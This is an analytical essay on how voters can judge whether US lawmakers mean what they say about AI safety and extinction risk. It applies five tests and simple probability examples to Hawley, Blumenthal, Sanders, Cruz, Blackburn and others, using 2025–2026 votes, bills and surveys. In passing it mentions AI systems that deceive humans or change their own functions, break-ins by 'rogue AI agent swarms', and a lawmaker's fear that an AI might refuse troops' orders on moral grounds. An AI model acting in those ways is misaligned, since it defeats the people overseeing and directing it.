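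Campaign statements still have some value as evidence. Robert Thomson and colleagues checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries for *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017). Governing parties kept many of them, especially when they didn't share power. In *The Legislative Legacy of Congressional Campaigns* (2011), Tracy Sulkin found that what winning candidates had advertised was a fairly good guide to the bills they later worked on. But a member can't pass a law alone, and a promise to "stand up to Big Tech" is too vague to check.

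A popular statement is weak evidence that a politician is sincere. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a candidate is sincere about AI safety, meaning that she would still act on it if it hurt her career. The candidate then says that AI companies need strong safety rules. Most voters agree, so perhaps 90% of sincere politicians and 80% of insincere ones would say the same. Among 100 politicians of each kind, 170 would make the statement and 90 of those would be sincere, so the chance that this candidate is sincere rises only from 50% to 53%.

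Now suppose she votes for a safety bill that her party's leaders and donors oppose. If 60% of sincere politicians and 15% of insincere ones would do that, the chance that she is sincere rises to 80% (60 out of 75). If she votes against the bill, the chance falls to 32% (40 out of 125), because 40% of sincere politicians and 85% of insincere ones would also vote against it. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

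Repeating a popular statement doesn't help much either. A politician will reuse a line that gets applause, so the tenth speech adds almost nothing to the first. Ten pieces of evidence as weak as that first speech would raise the chance to 76% only if they were independent.

### Five tests

Each of these questions looks for something that sincere politicians do more often than insincere ones:

1. Did the politician hold the view before it was popular?
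2. Does the politician say the same thing to donors as to voters?
3. Has the politician paid for it, for example by losing money, allies or votes?
4. Did the view survive when the leader of the politician's own party said the opposite?
5. Has the politician backed specific legislation?

To call a politician's view early, we need to know when that view became popular. Most Americans told pollsters in 2025 that they wanted AI safety rules, but talking about extinction gained a politician little attention until September 2026. Statements from 2023 or 2024 are clearly early. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, published a bipartisan road map for AI legislation after months of briefings. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), the road map and the material published with it mentioned existential risk only once. *US-China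 perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) notes that the road map did call for work on how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is and how dangerous it would be.

Outsiders seldom hear what a candidate tells donors, so they can rarely use that as a test. Legislation is much easier to check. Unlike a slogan, a bill with definitions, deadlines and penalties gives opponents something to attack. But most bills die without a vote, and their sponsors know it, so introducing one can also be a way to take a public position.

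All five questions apply equally to politicians who want light rules. Someone who says regulation would let China win may also be telling donors or a party leader what they want to hear.

### Hawley and Blumenthal

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the May 2023 hearing where he questioned Sam Altman about the end of humanity. Josh Hawley was the senior Republican on his subcommittee. In September 2023 the two published a plan to license the most advanced AI models. Two years later they introduced S. 2938, which would require the Energy Department to run a testing program for advanced AI. Developers that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

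They were still pushing it on September 15, 2026, the day after President Trump called the danger a hoax. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that they had written to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, citing recent break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms". Two weeks later, on the day Trump hosted AI executives for lunch, Hawley published an article calling for mandatory tests before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

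Hawley took up the issue early, he has a specific bill, and he kept his position when his party's leader took the opposite one. It is harder to say what he has lost by doing so. Missouri re-elected him in 2024, so he doesn't face voters again until 2030. He also had another reason to take up AI. He opened an investigation of Google in 2017 as Missouri's attorney general, and a politician known for fighting technology companies might well oppose AI companies too, whatever he thought about extinction. His remark that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" is about people using technology to become something other than human, which is a different fear from losing control of a machine.

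Blumenthal has done nearly the same things, but we can infer less about his sincerity from them. No Democratic president has called AI risk a hoax, and few voters in Connecticut would punish a senator for regulating technology companies. He came closest to defying his party when he pressed for licenses while Schumer's road map barely mentioned the danger. Unlike Hawley, he hasn't had to stand up to a president of his own party, so we can't tell whether he would.

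Other early statements came from people with little to gain. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican about to retire from the Senate, joined three colleagues in proposing federal oversight of AI's most extreme risks. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had said by mid-2024 that Congress must not ignore experts who worried about the end of humanity, even if the chance was one in a thousand. He also enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies. That effort shows that he takes AI seriously, but not that he expects a catastrophe.

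### Sanders and Cruz

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as covering AI that exceeds human thinking across subjects or could destroy humanity. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. The bill would also ban models with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans, change their own functions or help design biological weapons. If read literally, this ban might cover some models already on sale.

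Sanders openly linked the issue to the election. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." That supports Trump's complaint that politicians were using the issue, but it is weak evidence that Sanders was pretending. Someone who believed that AI might kill everyone would also want candidates to talk about it before an election. Sanders wasn't on the ballot and, at 85, may never run again.

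Sanders's bill is specific, but it had almost no chance of passing a Republican Congress, so it didn't force him to give anything up. It also fits with his decades of attacks on billionaires. In November 2025 he said the real question about AI was who controls it and for what purpose. A harder test would be a safety law that let large companies keep control of AI but made it much less likely to escape human control. Sanders should vote for that law if he cares mainly about extinction, but he might not if his main concern is corporate power.

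Ted Cruz has been at least as consistent on the other side. In November 2016, when few voters were thinking about AI, he chaired what is usually described as the first congressional hearing on it. OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified, and Cruz warned against losing the lead to China and Russia. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Trump agrees with him about state laws and China, so Cruz hasn't had to choose between his view and supporting his party's leader.

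Cruz is less consistent about procedure. On September 29, 2026, he blocked a Democratic safety bill, saying that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner" and that AI laws needed support from both parties. A year earlier he had tried to use a budget bill, which needed no Democratic votes, to stop states from regulating AI. He also said that he shared the concerns about safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that those talks had paused and that Cruz was "frustrated". Cruz had told a reporter that AI companies were rent-seeking, so he may want a safety law but distrust the ones they support. He could also be delaying, and the two would look the same until his committee voted on a bill.

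### The vote of 99 to 1

The Senate's vote of July 1, 2025, on state AI laws is very weak evidence of what senators believed, even though almost every senator took part.

The House had passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in May, as part of a huge budget bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and then said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the provision to pressure states through federal broadband money. Opponents of the provision included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement from Democratic senator Maria Cantwell.

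Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first made a deal with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now*). By the end of the day news of the deal came out, she was leading the effort to remove the moratorium altogether, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). She explained that the wording could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

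At about four in the morning, Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, which he had been championing to his colleagues, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. He is very unlikely to have changed his mind overnight. He had lost, and he admitted that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to a report in *The Hill* quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. If 99% of sincere politicians and 99% of insincere ones vote the same way, a voter who was 50% sure that one of them was sincere should still be 50% sure after seeing that vote. The debate was also mostly about children, musicians and consumer protection, so a senator could vote to keep state AI laws without having any opinion about extinction.

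The one vote to keep the moratorium is more informative. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast it two days after announcing that he would retire, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit" (Daily Caller News Foundation). Because he was retiring, the vote carried little political risk, but he also had nothing to gain from voters by misrepresenting his views. He probably wasn't trying to please Trump either, since he was defying him over the rest of the budget bill. He may simply have thought that fifty sets of AI rules were a bad idea.

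Blackburn's switch had an obvious political benefit. Nashville's musicians were worried about AI copies of their voices, Tennessee had passed a law against such copies in 2024, and five weeks after the vote she announced a run for governor. But she kept working on the problem for fifteen months after the vote. On September 30, 2026, she asked the Senate to pass a bill letting people sue over AI deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), and Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Her persistence is better evidence than one vote that she means what she says, but only about deepfakes.

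### A candidate who changed his tone

Dave Min, a California Democrat who narrowly won his House seat in 2024, sounded alarmed about AI early in 2026, telling a roundtable that without proactive planning "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". This was probably the roundtable the House held in April, since his website carries an article about it. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) says that each lawmaker there described their anxieties. Republicans spoke too, and one of them, John McGuire of Virginia, worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American troops use lethal force.

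In June the news site NOTUS, which was building a database of members' views, told Min that it had classed him as "critical" of AI. He replied with a statement about "tremendous innovation" that also mentioned safety and jobs. NOTUS then moved him to "mixed", according to its article *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*.

Min's two statements don't contradict each other, since a technology can be exciting and also cause a revolution. But he emphasized the danger when talking to people who were worried and the benefits when a reporter was about to label him a critic. Press staff for other Democrats were anxious about the label too. After NOTUS emailed members, they called to say it was too simple, and NOTUS moved about a dozen Democrats out of the "critical" group. Only one Democrat classed as "positive" objected. One possible reason for the nervousness is AI campaign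 money, which Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS obviously affects members of Congress. Another is that "critical" is a crude word for someone who wants safety rules and also likes new medicines.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, did the reverse. The White House pressed him to drop a bill requiring AI companies to be more open about their models. He kept campaigning on AI safety for months and then won his race for the state Senate, according to Encode AI, an advocacy group that agrees with him. Defying the White House was risky for a Utah Republican, though his win suggests the risk was smaller than it looked.

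The table compares the six federal politicians. It leaves out what they told donors, because no reliable record of that exists for any of them.

| Politician | Early record | What it has cost | Own party's leader | Specific proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley, for strict rules | 2023 | Little visible | Contradicted Trump | Mandatory testing with daily fines |
| Blumenthal, for strict rules | 2023 | Little visible | No serious conflict | The same bill |
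| Sanders, for a ban | Mostly on jobs and corporate power | Little visible | No serious conflict | Ban and new department |
| Cruz, for light rules | 2016 | A public defeat in 2025 | Agreed with Trump | Limits on state laws, federal exemptions |
| Blackburn, for state laws | By 2025 | Broke a deal with Cruz | Opposed a deal Trump supported | Right to sue over deepfakes |
| Min, mixed | Early 2026 | Little visible | No serious conflict | None in the cases above |

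### Asking for things that one senator can refuse

Much of what the Senate did about AI in September 2026 consisted of requests for unanimous consent, in which a senator asks to pass a bill at once and it passes unless somebody objects. One objection can stop the bill without the other 98 senators having to say what they think.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who was up for re-election five weeks later, made such a request on September 29. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set binding standards. Developers would have had to show the board new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. The bill didn't have a number yet, so Warner probably expected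 an objection. He promised to keep pushing it, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

Republicans also blocked each other. Two days after Trump's hoax posts, John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a bill on AI "kill switches", and his fellow Republican Rand Paul of Kentucky stopped it (Touchberry 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Kennedy had no reason to serve a Democratic election strategy. Paul has opposed most new federal powers throughout his career, so anyone would have predicted his objection before AI became an issue.

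Democrats also made demands that required no sacrifice from them. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). They were in the minority and knew he would probably refuse. When Republicans brought up a House-passed bill to protect households from data centers' energy costs, Senate Democrats blocked it because it didn't go far enough (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). They might have done so because they wanted a stronger law or because they preferred to keep the issue for the November election.

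A compromise is better evidence, because each side has to give something up. In June, before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan proposed national AI rules that would override state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Trahan accepted a limit on state power that many Democrats dislike, and Obernolte accepted federal oversight that many Republicans dislike, though neither needed to make these concessions to get television coverage.

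### What databases and surveys show

The NOTUS database covers about 255 members, nearly half of Congress. Its author read public statements and bills, sorted members into three groups, and then asked them whether she had classified them correctly. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical, while fewer than 15% of either party held the other party's majority view. She acknowledges that the sorting was subjective, and it measured attitudes to AI in general.

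The partisan split is fairly new. In December 2024 a House task force of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by 2026 members' views mostly followed party lines. That suggests many members take their position from their party. A more innocent explanation is that the parties have always disagreed about regulation, and the disagreement only showed when vague recommendations became bills.

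*What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for concern about extinction more directly. It used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to collect every member's public statements on AI and another, GPT-4o, to score them. Claude found nothing substantial from 151 members. Only about 20 took AGI seriously, and the post lists 21 (ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders). But six of the ten Republicans worried mainly about losing a race with China, and most of the members with the highest scores for existential concern were Democrats. The author checked the quotations in the post but warns that the scores are noisy. A member who had thought hard about extinction but said nothing in public would score zero.

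Political scientists have done this kind of work more carefully on other questions. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analyzed speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Parties raised the subject about equally often but said very different things about it. Of the radical-left speakers who took a clear view, about nine in ten called AI a threat to work, while right-wing parties mostly talked about opportunity and productivity. No comparable study of speeches in Congress about extinction seems to exist.

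Anonymous surveys would help with the question about donors and voters, because nobody can reward or punish an anonymous answer, but the available ones did not survey members of Congress or candidates. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the congressional aides surveyed wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules rather than a single federal set. Aides write bills but don't vote on them, and the question did not concern extinction.

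The most relevant survey covers 111 national security professionals, including retired admirals and generals and former under secretaries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) presents it as the first of its kind. The survey shows that some people who don't need votes also fear catastrophe, but it doesn't measure whether senators do.

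### Do donations and shareholdings change positions?

Research on other issues is mixed. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies, most of which found no clear effect of donations on votes in Congress. But donors do get better access. In a 2016 experiment by Kalla and Broockman, an activist group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group described its members as donors rather than as constituents.

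Shareholdings may matter more directly. Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent found that members with money in financial companies were more likely to vote for the 2008 bank rescue. Researchers would have trouble using votes to test whether members who own Nvidia or Microsoft shares are more likely to oppose AI rules, because Congress has held so few votes on AI safety and the most famous one had a single dissenter. They could use bill sponsorships instead, but members who own technology shares may have bought them because they were already optimistic about technology.

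### Does it matter what they really believe?

Some people would say that trying to judge politicians' sincerity is hopeless, because motives are usually mixed and politicians may not know their own. Hawley can fear AI, dislike Google and want to be president at the same time. A senator who takes up AI safety because of a poll may come to believe in it after giving many speeches about it. No test can separate these motives, and voters who try will probably conclude that the politicians they already liked are sincere.

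Voters arguably need to predict how a member will act, and her beliefs matter only as far as they help with that. If she reliably votes for safety testing because her district demands it, her vote counts the same whether or not she believes in it. Elections are supposed to make politicians respond to voters in this way. An opportunist whose district wants safety testing may even be more useful than a believer who can't make a deal.

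Belief still matters when the incentives change. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI safety rules become unpopular during a senator's term, perhaps because a stock market crash makes any restriction look reckless. A sincere supporter votes for the rules 90% of the time either way. An opportunist does so 90% of the time while they are popular, but only 10% of the time once they aren't. Before the term starts, a voter should expect the opportunist to support the rules 66% of the time. These numbers are invented too, but they show that an opportunist can be fairly reliable while the rules are popular but unreliable when the rules most need defenders.

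That change is happening on a small scale in the weeks after the midterms. Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said that if no catastrophe came first, Congress should take up AI safety in the session between the election and January. Cruz said that his committee would have to consider the bill with Klobuchar then, if at all. Share prices have fallen, and neither party can win a seat this year by talking about AI, so members who keep working on a safety bill gain less from it than they did in September.
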